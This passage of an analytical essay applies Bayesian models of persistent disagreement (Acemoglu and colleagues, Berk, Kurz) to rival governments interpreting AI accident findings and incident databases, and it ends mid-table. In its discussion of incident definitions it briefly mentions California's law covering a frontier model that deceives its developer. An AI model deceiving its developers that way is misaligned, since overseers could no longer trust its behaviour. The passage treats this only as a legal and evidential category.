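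Two governments can also end up opposed if one of them is too sure of itself. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that applies easily to AI accidents. Both governments believe that at least 75% of findings are alarming under the inherent-risk hypothesis. One believes that at most 25% are alarming under the operator-error hypothesis, while the other believes that at most 1% are. Now suppose that 24.5% of the findings on record are alarming. The first government concludes that operator error is to blame. The second expected either at most 1% or at least 75%, so it finds the record extremely unlikely under both hypotheses. But a share of 24.5% is slightly less unlikely if the real rate is 75% than if it is 1%, so the second government becomes certain of inherent risk. With the other beliefs unchanged, this can happen only if the second government's limit for operator error is below about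 1.2%.

The original running example has the same rigidity, though it is less visible. Suppose that the governments are certain of the 70% and 30% figures, but 55% of the findings are alarming. After 1,000 accidents, the surplus of alarming findings is about 100, which multiplies each government's odds by more than 10³⁶. Both are then practically certain of the inherent-risk hypothesis, but they agree only because neither ever questions its figures. Both also keep forecasting a 0.7 probability that the next finding will be alarming, although only 55% of the findings from a thousand accidents have been.

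Acemoglu and colleagues prefer full support, which means ruling out no share, partly because they find this rigidity unappealing. Their weightier reason is that ruling out a share treats a small probability as zero, which is safe only if small doubts and no doubts lead to similar behaviour. A party that rules nothing out always ends up forecasting the share it actually observes. But because it is willing to revise its view of what findings mean, it can never use them to settle the cause.

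### When the doubt is very small

In the running example, a tiny doubt about what the findings mean leaves only a tiny disagreement. If both governments reduce the chance they assign to a reversed meaning from 10% to 0.1%, and 70% of findings are alarming, their probabilities end at about 0.991 and 0.9999. The result changes if the governments also differ slightly over what record to expect.

In the 2016 paper's main example, two parties give the inherent-risk hypothesis priors of 1/3 and 2/3. To fill in some numbers, suppose each is 99% sure that findings are informative and that it knows the long-run share of alarming findings to within half a percentage point. The first party expects 70% of findings to be alarming under inherent risk and 30% under operator error. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each gives a 1% chance that the findings are uninformative, in which case any share is equally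 likely under either hypothesis.

Suppose the share settles at 70%. The first party expected this under the inherent-risk hypothesis. It gave shares in that narrow band a weight of about 99 under inherent risk and 0.01 under operator error, so R is about 1/9,900 and its probability of inherent risk rises from 1/3 to nearly 1. The second party expected 72% or 28%. It gave a share of 70% the same weight of 0.01 under both hypotheses, so R is 1. It concludes that the findings are uninformative and stays at 2/3.

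| Long-run share of alarming findings | First party (prior 1/3) | Second party (prior 2/3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 72% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| About 70% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| About 30% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| About 28% | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Anything else | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Whatever the record, the gap between the two parties' probabilities is always about one third or more. Shrinking the doubt from 1% to one in a million does not close it, as long as the parties' expected shares are far enough apart that the bands do not overlap. Because the bands can be as narrow as we like, the expected shares can be as close as we like. On average, each party expects the gap to grow from 1/3 to 5/9. If both had started at 1/2, each would have been almost certain that their probabilities would end up 1/2 apart.

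Acemoglu and colleagues prove two relevant theorems. Theorem 1 shows that learning is robust. As a party's doubts about the long-run shares shrink towards zero, the probability that it becomes nearly certain of the true hypothesis rises towards 1. It would remain unconvinced only if it saw a share that it had thought nearly as likely under the false hypothesis as under the true one. Once its guesses cluster tightly around a different share for each hypothesis, it gives almost no probability to seeing such a share.

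By Theorem 2, agreement is not robust in the same way. Suppose the parties know what findings mean, and perhaps even hold identical views. Adding a suitable, vanishingly small doubt to any such model makes both parties nearly certain that their views will always differ by at least some fixed amount. If their priors differ, such a gap remains on every record in which the share of alarming findings settles down. The proof builds the doubts as in the example with 70% and 72%, but for any number of hypotheses and kinds of finding.

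The theorem shows that some small doubts about what accidents mean can make disagreement last, but it doesn't show how common such doubts are. If both parties have exactly the same expectations and add the same small doubt to them, they still come to agree. If their expectations differ, the outcome depends on how quickly the probabilities each party assigns fall as the shares move away from those it expects. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey, describes the result as showing that agreement "can fail" under arbitrarily small uncertainty about the model, which is about as strong a claim as the theorem supports.

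### Why each party expects the other not to learn

In the example, the first party is almost certain that the share will be near 70% or near 30%, and in either case it will learn the truth. It also knows that the second party expects 72% or 28% and would take 70% as a sign that the findings are worthless. So the first party expects to learn the truth and expects the second party to fail. The second party expects the reverse. Each party correctly predicts how the other would react, and they disagree only about which record will occur.

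The parties know all this in advance, a situation Acemoglu and colleagues call "agreement to eventually disagree". It does not contradict the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1976 result, because the parties start from different priors. Aumann showed that two people who start from the same prior must have equal posteriors if each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows, and so on. The parties here also have no private information to exchange, so telling each other their opinions would not change anything.

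Two governments could both be confident that future accidents will reveal the truth and still not expect those accidents to bring them into agreement, because each expects its rival to misread the record. This expectation can affect what people do before any accident happens. In one of the paper's examples, it leads a buyer to delay a purchase that would otherwise go through at once.

A critic could fairly object that nobody behaves like the second party. A government that expected 72% of findings to be alarming and got 70% would probably decide that its estimate was slightly off and that the inherent-risk hypothesis was true, rather than throw out the whole record. We could require that more alarming findings never lower a party's belief in inherent risk, which economists call a monotonicity condition. In the working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues show that in an example like this one, monotonicity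 would lead at least one party to expect agreement.

Theorem 3 in the 2016 paper shows that some disagreement remains even under this condition. The construction in effect gives the parties slightly different standards of proof. Suppose the sceptical government accepts the inherent-risk hypothesis only if more than 70.5% of findings are alarming and accepts the operator-error hypothesis if fewer than 31.5% are. The worried government's thresholds are 68.5% and 29.5%. Each government goes back to its prior if the share of alarming findings falls between its two thresholds.

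The worried government thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is inherently risky. If it is, that government expects a share of 69%, which would convince it but fall just short of convincing its rival. If operator error is to blame instead, it expects 29%, which would convince both governments of that. The sceptical government thinks there is a 90% chance that operator error is to blame. In that case it expects a share of 31%, which would convince it but not the worried government. If AI is inherently risky, it expects 71%, which would convince both.

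So each government expects agreement only if its own preferred hypothesis is false. It thinks that hypothesis is probably true, in which case it expects to be proved right while its rival's view doesn't change, leaving a gap of about 0.9 between them. The theorem is weaker than Theorem 2 because neither party is certain of lasting disagreement. But I find it easier to believe, because it needs only that each government ask for slightly stronger evidence before accepting the other's view. The thresholds are still very sharp, and a share just below the threshold would probably partly convince real officials, which would make the lasting gap smaller.

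### When shared evidence widens the gap

So far, both governments in the running example have had the same doubts about what findings mean. Suppose now that the sceptical government thinks the usual and reversed meanings are equally likely. It then learns nothing from the findings, and its R is 1 whatever the record. The worried government still gives the usual meaning a 90% chance. If 70% of findings are alarming, the worried government's estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while the sceptical government's stays at 0.10. The gap between them grows from 0.80 to 0.89, even though both have seen every finding.

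A record with 30% alarming findings would have narrowed the gap to 0.40, because the worried government's belief would have fallen to 0.50. The worried government gives the first outcome a probability of 0.82 and this one 0.18, and the average gap, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.80, the same as at the start. The average must stay the same because a Bayesian can't expect its own belief to rise or fall on average, and the sceptical government's belief doesn't move. The gap can therefore widen on some records but not on all of them.

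Smaller gaps can widen whichever record the governments see. If both governments start at 0.50 and interpret findings as above, one moves to 0.90 after a share of 70% or to 0.10 after a share of 30%, while the other stays at 0.50. They end 0.40 apart either way. If they start at 0.55 and 0.45, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.47 or 0.33. The working paper's Theorem 4 shows more generally that if the two parties' values of R differ by at least some fixed amount at every possible share, there is a range of priors from which the gap is certain to grow.

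Neither government here rules out anything that its rival thinks possible, whereas the polarization that Nielsen and Stewart describe arises between parties who disagree about what is impossible. The theorem also suggests that governments with similar views of AI could come to disagree after accidents if one trusts the findings more than the other does. That would be a poor reason to avoid investigating accidents, because the governments' forecasts of future findings would still improve and converge.

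A higher share of alarming findings can leave a government less worried. With the narrow expectations from the example above, a worried government expects 70% of findings to be alarming if the risk is inherent and 30% if operator error is to blame, give or take half a point. If 70% are alarming, its probability that the risk is inherent rises from 0.90 to almost 1. If 90% are alarming, it concludes that the findings are uninformative, and its probability ends at 0.90.

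The working paper has a more extreme version, in which the government ends up below its prior. Here the government thinks that if it is wrong about the shares, the most likely reason is that findings point the wrong way. In the paper's example, the government has a doubt of 1%. Outside the narrow band it expected, it considers any given share on the "wrong" side of one half to be 100 times as likely as one on the expected side. A record with 90% alarming findings then makes R equal to 100, so the worried government's odds go from 9:1 to 9:100, and its probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.08. If a rival had expected a slightly different share, each government would be nearly certain in advance that one of them would end with a probability close to 1 and the other with a probability close to 0.

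Few governments would reason this way. When a record surprises people, they more often dismiss it as worthless than conclude that it proves the opposite of what it seems to. The milder version, in which a government loses confidence in the evidence and returns to its old opinion, seems much more realistic.

### Is it reasonable to rule nothing out?

Full support is more than a technicality, because it requires a party to allow that evidence might point the other way, and people generally know which way evidence points. If inspectors keep finding radioactive residue at sites in a country, we should not become less suspicious that it has a secret nuclear weapons programme. Having more papers in a leading journal ought to improve a candidate's chances of promotion. Both examples come from Acemoglu and colleagues, who credit them to an anonymous referee.

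Acemoglu and colleagues reply by considering what happens as residue turns up at more sites. Residue at one site is strong evidence of a weapons programme, and residue at three would probably be conclusive. But if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, we would start to suspect that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to another compound or the local geography, rather than conclude that every building contained a nuclear facility.

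In the promotion case, a university president has to decide whether to promote a candidate from outside her own field. The head of the department tells her that journal A publishes only exceptional work. The candidate has three papers there, so the president approves, and two more would make her more enthusiastic. But if the candidate had 200 papers in journal A, or 2,000, the president would begin to doubt what she had been told about the journal. She would have thought such a record almost impossible, but on seeing it she would find it easier to believe she had been misinformed than that one person had written 2,000 exceptional papers.

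These examples show convincingly that sensible people keep some doubt about what their evidence means, and that extreme evidence reveals this doubt. An investigator who returned an alarming finding after every accident, however minor, would lose credibility in the same way. So it is reasonable to assume that a government would not rule anything out. The examples give less support to the stronger results. The president's doubts begin somewhere between 5 papers and 2,000, whereas the second party in the 70% and 72% example discards the whole record over a difference of two percentage points. Ordinary records produce lasting disagreement only if the parties have either a substantial doubt, like the 10% in the running example, or the sharp thresholds in the theorems.

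In both examples, the observer could also check what they were told. Inspectors could send samples to a second laboratory, and the president could read the journal. The parties in Acemoglu and colleagues' model only receive signals, and the paper notes that letting them gather information actively would not fix the problem unless it restored identification. Checking what the signals mean might do that. In the running example, the two governments could have developers stage accidents by deliberately making an ordinary mistake, then have investigators examine them without knowing which ones were staged. If 30% of the findings on staged accidents were alarming, that would rule out the reversed meaning. A long-run share of 70% among real accidents would then eliminate the operator-error hypothesis for both governments, as long as both accepted that the staged accidents were like the real ones.

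## How many accidents, and how much certainty, agreement needs

In the example with expected shares of 70% and 72%, the second party discarded the record because of a miss of just two percentage points. Whether a small doubt about findings leads to lasting disagreement depends on how governments explain such misses. Acemoglu and colleagues give an exact condition in their 2016 paper.

### When a small doubt does little harm

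Theorem 4 concerns two parties whose doubts about the long-run share of alarming findings shrink towards zero. Suppose the first party expects a share of p if the inherent-risk hypothesis is true. As its doubt shrinks, it becomes nearly certain that in that case the share will settle near p and it will learn the truth. It can count on agreement only if a share of p would also convince the second party. Write R₂ for the second party's R, which is small when a share favours inherent risk. The condition is

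R₂(p) → 0 as the doubts shrink

An equivalent condition must hold for the share that the first party expects under operator error, and both conditions must also hold with the parties' roles swapped. If all four hold, both parties become nearly certain that they will agree. If any fails, at least one party still gives some probability to a lasting disagreement, and if all four fail, both parties are nearly certain of one. In the example above, R₂(0.70) is 1 however small the doubt, so agreement fails.

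The theorem assumes that R approaches its limit evenly across the shares near the expected ones. Without that assumption, the condition can be wrong. For instance, two parties with identical expectations can agree even though the limit of R is 1 everywhere.

For example, suppose the first party expects 70% of findings to be alarming under inherent risk and 30% under operator error, while the second expects 80% and 20%. If the share of alarming findings settles at 70%, the second party's prediction was off by 10 points under inherent risk and by 50 points under operator error. Its R is therefore the likelihood it gave to a 50-point miss divided by the likelihood it gave to a 10-point miss.

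Suppose first that its errors follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two misses are then two and ten standard deviations, and R is about 10⁻²¹, so the second party becomes practically certain of inherent risk, as the first party does. If the second party had been surer of its estimate, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, R would be about 10⁻⁸³. Distributions like this have *thin tails*, which means the likelihood of a miss falls very fast with its size. As the doubt shrinks, the larger of two misses becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with the smaller, so a small doubt does not prevent agreement.

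In a distribution with *fat tails*, the likelihood of a miss falls only as a power of its size. If it falls with the square, as in the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a miss five times as large is 25 times less likely, however small the doubt. R stays at 1/25. If both parties started at 0.5, the second ends at 25/26, or about 0.96, while the first ends close to 1, which leaves a gap of about 0.04. For equal priors the general formula is

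gap = yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

where y is the smaller miss, x is the larger miss and a is the exponent. If the parties expect 60% and 90%, the misses are 30 and 50 points, and the gap is about 0.26.

The next table also uses the priors from the running example. It assumes fat tails with exponent 2, vanishingly small doubts, and an accident record that matches what the worried government expected if the risk is inherent.

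| Shares the worried and sceptical governments expect | Sceptical government's R | Gap if both priors are 0.5 | Gap if priors are 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 72% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 70% and 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

A difference of two points now does almost no harm, whereas it left a gap of at least a third when the second party treated every unexpected share as equally uninformative. The working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues shows that, in general, parties with small doubts and nearly equal expectations end up nearly agreeing if R changes smoothly with the share. Two governments that want future accidents to bring them closer to agreement would therefore gain most from settling beforehand what share of alarming findings each hypothesis predicts.

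Doubt about its own model gives a government's predictions fat tails. Suppose the second party is 99% sure that its standard deviation is 5 points but allows a 1% chance that it is 50. A miss of 50 points is then much less improbable, because the party may have overrated its own precision, and R rises from 10⁻²¹ to about 1 in 220. Averaging over a suitable spread of possible standard deviations turns the normal distribution into the *t*-distribution, which has fat tails. A government with fat tails uses a surprising record to judge its model as well as to decide between inherent risk and operator error, so the record does less to settle the choice between those two explanations than it would for a government with thin tails.

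Agreement therefore comes more easily to governments that never question their models, although they may agree on the wrong hypothesis.

The 2016 paper contains two slips. The summary list on page 208 swaps the two cases, pairing fat tails ("regularly varying" in the paper) with agreement and thin tails ("rapidly varying") with disagreement. The derivation above the list, the explanation below it and the working paper all have the cases the right way round. The introduction also puts the log-normal distribution among the fat tails, while section 4.3 puts it among the thin ones. Section 4.3 is right, because the log-normal density eventually falls faster than any power of the distance.

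### A long stretch of agreement

The results so far describe beliefs after unlimited evidence. Theorem 5 in the 2016 paper covers the period before that and is more encouraging. It applies to parties who would come to agree if they had no doubts about what findings mean. For any gap between their beliefs, such as 0.01, and any length of time, such as 1,000 findings, if their doubts are small enough, they will very probably come that close and stay that close for that long.

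This is because a short record gives only coarse information. The parties that expect 70% and 72%, each with a 1% doubt and priors of 1/3 and 2/3, both put the probability of inherent risk above 0.99 after 100 findings, 70 of them alarming. Neither can yet tell a long-run share of 70% from one of 72%, because chance alone moves the share in a sample of 100 by four or five points. If the record stays at 70%, the second party needs about 13,000 findings before it thinks "the findings are uninformative" as likely as its original view. By then its probability of inherent risk has fallen to about 0.83 and is moving back toward its prior of 2/3.

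The two parties can start to diverge much sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues plot the expected disagreement between two parties with the same priors, using a number m to vary the size of their doubts. When m is near 1,000, each party thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the findings are uninformative, and is otherwise sure of the long-run share to about three decimal places. The expected disagreement falls at first, but after about 30 observations it starts to rise rapidly towards 5/9. Smaller doubts delay the rise, as do expected shares that are closer together, because telling those shares apart takes more findings.

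Two governments disagree early on because of their different priors, and much later because of their different models. In between, they may agree well enough to act together. Whether they reach that middle period depends on how many findings they get. In the original running example, 15 accidents were enough to narrow the gap to about 0.05, but the odds were known and a trusted investigation followed every accident.

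### How many accidents there are to learn from

There appear to be plenty of accidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports, using Stanford University figures, that the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of media reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. The pace has not slowed since, as the AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July.

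Most of these incidents are weak evidence about whether AI is inherently dangerous. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by cause and type of harm, found that people caused 51% of the incidents on purpose. The most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Deepfake fraud is about as probable under the inherent-risk hypothesis as under the operator-error hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a thousand such cases would hardly change either government's view. Only 2% of the incidents happened before a system's release, when developers might catch it doing something they had not asked for.

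Some entries in AI incident databases stretch the idea of an AI accident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to one database's entry on smog from the gas turbines that power a data centre. It also notes that the databases lack details, such as a system's version number, that an analyst would need to check whether more capable systems fail more often.

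Repeated stories also inflate the count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD monitor had 8 and 77. After removing duplicates and articles describing a general pattern, they found one individual case among the OECD's matches for 2024 and three for 2025, so the nearly tenfold rise in matches reflected an increase of only two cases.

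The people who classify incidents also sometimes disagree about what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and had more than one coder label a random 150 of them. Before discussing their differences, the coders agreed acceptably on the type of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed, which is the question that divides the two governments. Language models also disagree when they classify incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three of them to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories and needed a separate tier for incidents on which the three could not agree.

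Governments also disagree over which events count as AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" in which harm has occurred. California's law also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Such an event would be strong evidence for the inherent-risk hypothesis, but European officials using their own definition might never receive a report of it. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

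*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists among its limitations that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and give too much weight to large, English-speaking developers. This is a further problem for rival governments, because a Chinese official could reasonably say that the record is mostly about American systems.

The number of findings that bear on the dispute is therefore probably much smaller than the totals, and few of them have been investigated in a way both sides would accept. If so, the governments are still in the early period, when their prior beliefs largely determine their conclusions, and their present disagreement is weak evidence that they will disagree permanently.

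### Systems that change between accidents

All the models in this section assume that the process that produces the findings stays the same. The parties treat findings as *exchangeable*, which means that the order does not matter. Ten reassuring findings followed by ten alarming ones count the same as twenty that alternate between the two.

The assumption that findings are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, suits AI badly. The systems a government sees in 2026 differ from those it saw in 2023, and the inherent-risk hypothesis itself includes the claim that failures grow with capability. If that claim is right, alarming findings should become more common. Their order is then some of the best evidence available, and parties who treat the findings as exchangeable ignore it.

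The economist Mordecai Kurz studied the more general problem in the 1990s. As Acemoglu and colleagues summarize his work, people can agree about long-run frequencies and still hold different beliefs because the underlying probabilities change over time. Suppose 30% of findings have been alarming in some years and 70% in others, with no obvious pattern. Two governments could agree that the long-run average is 50% and disagree completely about which kind of year comes next.

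Old evidence also loses value as AI systems change. Suppose the inherent-risk hypothesis is true and each generation of systems has five accidents, with the same odds as in the original running example. Alarming findings then outnumber reassuring ones by an average of two per generation. Suppose also that both governments halve the weight of all earlier findings whenever a new generation arrives. The effective surplus of alarming findings grows from 2 to 3 to 3.5, but it never exceeds 4. At a surplus of 4, the sceptical government's probability is 0.77 and the worried government's is above 0.99. The gap of 0.23 would remain after a hundred generations, although neither government doubts what any finding means. Halving is an arbitrary choice, and governments that considered old systems a better guide to new ones would come closer to agreement.

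A rising count of incidents is hard to use as evidence because it can have several causes. Mengesha and colleagues separate how often people report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. Using OpenAI's published figures and surveys of chatbot use, they estimate that conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of all these conversations fell from 60% to about a third.

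A worried government could cite the first figure and a sceptical one the second, and both would be reporting the estimate accurately. The estimate is also shaky because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Allowing for uncertainty in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and a 10% probability that harm per use was rising. For the remaining 32%, the data could not support a classification.

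Usage figures would help to separate these explanations, but nobody publishes them for most kinds of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) instead uses substitutes, such as the miles that self-driving cars have covered in California, and adjusts for changes in public attention with Google search trends. It also has to correct for delays, since databases often record an incident days or months after it happened. The categories used to classify incidents also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would fix that, but would make the old and new counts harder to compare.

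### What ordinary accidents show about extreme ones

The governments' most serious disagreement is about catastrophes, and ordinary accidents are a poor guide to those. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025. Suppose none of them was a catastrophe. Even if each had the same 1 in 400 chance of becoming one, there would be about a 5% probability that none did.

Now suppose the worried government puts the chance of a catastrophe per incident at 1 in 10,000 and the sceptical government puts it at 1 in a million. The record of 1,200 incidents without a catastrophe is only 1.13 times as likely if the sceptical government is right. Raising that ratio to 20 would take about 30,000 such incidents, more than 80 years' worth at the 2025 rate. A single catastrophe would be 100 times as likely if the worried government is right.

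We could try to estimate the chance of large accidents from the sizes of smaller ones, but the answer depends on the shape of the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose 1 incident in 100 causes more than $10 million of damage. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an incident causes more than $1 billion is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, effectively zero. If the chance of exceeding a given loss is instead inversely proportional to that loss, the chance of exceeding $1 billion is 1 in 10,000. A database of ordinary incidents would have very few cases large enough to show which distribution was right. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that empirical data on AI risk are scarce and that rare extremes dominate the total when the tail is heavy.

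*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising. Its examples are an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which it dates to 2022, and a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blames false claims in Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Two cases don't establish a trend, and even if both trends are real, each government could again cite the one that supports its view.

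Estimating the loss from an event that has never happened also requires some idea of what the event would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that even the simplest calculation with an exponential distribution requires the analyst to specify how losses would be distributed if the event occurred, and that every plausible route to an extreme outcome is hard to anticipate. Analysts therefore often ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030 without further measures against them. The study describes these figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies, so a sceptical government could accept every incident on record and still reject the estimates.

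## Different causal models and distrust of whoever reports the accident

So far the two governments have disagreed about probabilities, but both have trusted the investigators. Real rivals may also have quite different theories of why AI systems fail, and one may not believe whoever reports a failure.

### Two theories, each held with certainty

Suppose the worried government keeps its original figures, expecting 70% of findings to be alarming under the inherent-risk hypothesis and 30% under the operator-error hypothesis. The sceptical government thinks AI companies work in such a hurry that careless operators alone would produce alarming findings 60% of the time, and that inherently dangerous systems would produce them 95% of the time. Neither government doubts its own figures. Investigators then look into 20 accidents and return 14 alarming findings.

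The 20 findings include eight more alarming ones than reassuring ones, which multiplies the worried government's odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 879, and takes them from 9:1 to about 7,900:1. For the sceptical government, an alarming finding multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, but a reassuring one divides them by eight. The 20 findings together divide its odds by about 421, taking them from 1:9 to about 1:3,800. Each government ends up practically certain of the view it started with.

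The statistician Robert Berk studied in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian with a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. With enough evidence, belief concentrates on whichever of the allowed hypotheses comes nearest to the truth. If a share ρ of findings is alarming, the distance to a hypothesis that predicts a share p is the cross-entropy:

H(ρ, p) = −[ρ log p + (1 − ρ) log(1 − p)]

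When ρ is 0.70, the distance is 0.63 to the sceptical government's 60% and 0.93 to its 95%, so the government settles on operator error. Multiplying the gap of 0.30 by the 20 findings gives the natural logarithm of the 421 above.

Beliefs may never settle, as Acemoglu and colleagues note in their summary of Berk. Suppose both governments use the 70% and 30% figures, and exactly half of all findings are alarming in the long run. The two hypotheses then fit equally badly, and the surplus of alarming over reassuring findings wanders without a trend. After 100 findings, a surplus of ten in either direction is common, and it multiplies or divides the odds by nearly 5,000. Both governments would keep swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. They would learn nothing from the findings, but they would mostly agree because their beliefs would swing together.

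Theorem 6 in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues gives the condition under which two parties with fixed models expect to agree. Apart from some unusual cases, both are certain of eventual agreement if and only if, for every share that either party thinks possible under a hypothesis, the nearest share that the other thinks possible belongs to the same hypothesis. In the example, the worried government expects 70% if the risk is inherent, but the sceptical government's nearest figure is 60%, which it expects from operator error. The worried government's nearest figure to that 60% is 70%, which it expects from inherent risk. So each gives a probability of 0.9 to a future in which the two are certain of opposite things.

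The paper's Example 3 shows how far apart the models must be for this to happen. It is the case, met earlier, in which a record with 24.5% alarming findings convinced one government of operator error and the other of inherent risk. Both thought that at least 75% of findings would be alarming under inherent risk. Let L be the largest share of alarming findings that the surer government allows under operator error. It becomes certain of inherent risk whenever the actual share exceeds

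cutoff = log(4(1 − L)) / log(3(1 − L)/L)

| Largest share allowed under operator error (L) | Cutoff for concluding inherent risk |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1.22% | 25% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 17% |

The other government allows for up to 25% of findings being alarming under operator error, so the two are certain to agree only if the cutoff is at least 25%. The cutoff is exactly 25% when the surer government expects at least 98.78% of findings to be reassuring under operator error, which is the paper's threshold of about 0.988. With L at 1%, an alarming finding is 75 times as probable at the nearest inherent-risk share as at the nearest operator-error share, while a reassuring finding favours operator error by a factor of only about four, so one alarming finding outweighs three reassuring ones.

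The two governments disagree about how likely this danger is. Suppose the less sure government thinks every share from 0% to 25% is equally likely under operator error. If operator error is to blame, it sees about a 3% chance that the record will convince the surer government of the wrong hypothesis when L is 1%, and about a 31% chance when L is 0.1%. The surer government is certain that the two will agree, because it expects no record in the range that would make them disagree.

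The condition in Theorem 6 can fail even when neither government makes an extreme claim, as in the example with 60% and 95%. The threshold of 0.988 seems reassuring because few officials would claim that operators who make mistakes almost never cause an alarming failure, but it comes from an example in which both governments have the same figures for inherent risk.

It is easier to show that rivals of this kind are mistaken than rivals who doubt what findings mean, because their forecasts stay different. The worried government keeps expecting 70% of findings to be alarming, and the sceptical government keeps expecting 60%. If 140 of 200 findings are alarming, an outsider can point out that the sceptical government expected 120, give or take about seven. The sceptical government would then have to consider percentages it had ruled out. This would improve its forecasts, but it would also have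 to decide how likely a share of 70% is under each hypothesis, which may bring back the doubt about causes.

### Learning from what other governments do

A government without its own investigators may judge the danger by watching how others react, which requires a model of the others as well as of AI. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang 2024) summarizes two results on people who learn from each other with slightly wrong models. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser (2021) found that learning still succeeds when the errors are minor, but Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2020) found that a small misunderstanding of other people's preferences can make it fail.

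Bohren and Hauser give conditions under which people with different wrong models become entrenched in opposite beliefs. Frick and colleagues instead describe a false consensus, in which everyone becomes certain of the same answer whatever the truth is. For example, if governments slightly overestimate how cautious others are, they see fewer restrictions on AI than they expected, conclude that the danger is smaller, and relax their own rules. Others observe that and relax further. Frick and colleagues also found that the damage depends on how many possible answers people are choosing among, so it is less alarming when there are only two.

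Blackwell and Dubins's convergence argument does not help here because it relies on a likelihood ratio that is a martingale only under the model a party holds. If that model is wrong, the ratio can drift in a predictable direction. In 2023, Frick and colleagues gave other methods for proving when beliefs converge in such cases.

Huang asks whether an observer who sees only people's choices can find out if their common source of information is worth anything. In her model, people act one after another, each seeing a private report from the source and the earlier choices. If the source is informative, they eventually settle on the correct choice. If it is worthless, the outcome depends on how often it produces extreme reports. Frequent extreme reports keep breaking the consensus, and the observer learns from the reversals that the source is worthless. If extreme reports are rare, people settle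 on a choice anyway, and the observer can't distinguish their consensus from one based on a good source. So a government that sees a dozen others adopt the same precautions can't tell from that alone whether they had good evidence, and would have to see the reports to find out.

### One reporter and two opinions of the reporter

Most governments learn of an accident from somebody with an interest in it, such as the developer, a competitor or a newspaper. Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and the reporter is either candid or slanted. After an accident, a candid reporter raises the alarm with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. A slanted one raises it with probability 0.9 in both cases. A slanted reporter may be trying to slow a rival down, but a newspaper that treats every fault as a crisis would behave the same way.

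Two governments agree on all these figures. The trusting government starts with a probability of 0.6 that the risk is high and 0.9 that the reporter is candid. The distrustful government starts at 0.2 and 0.5. Both treat the two questions as unrelated before the first report.

We can represent the distrustful government's beliefs as 1,000 equally likely worlds. The risk is high in 200 of them, and the reporter is candid in half of the high-risk worlds and half of the low-risk ones. When the risk is high, an alarm sounds in 80 of the 100 worlds with a candid reporter and 90 of the 100 with a slanted one. When the risk is low, it sounds in 80 of the 400 worlds with a candid reporter and 360 of the 400 with a slanted one. Of the 610 worlds with an alarm, the risk is high in 170 and the reporter is candid in 160. The alarm therefore raises the government's probability that the risk is high from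 0.20 to about 0.28, and lowers its probability that the reporter is candid from 0.50 to about 0.26.

| Alarms in a row | Trusting government: high risk | Trusting government: candid | Distrustful government: high risk | Distrustful government: candid | Gap over risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
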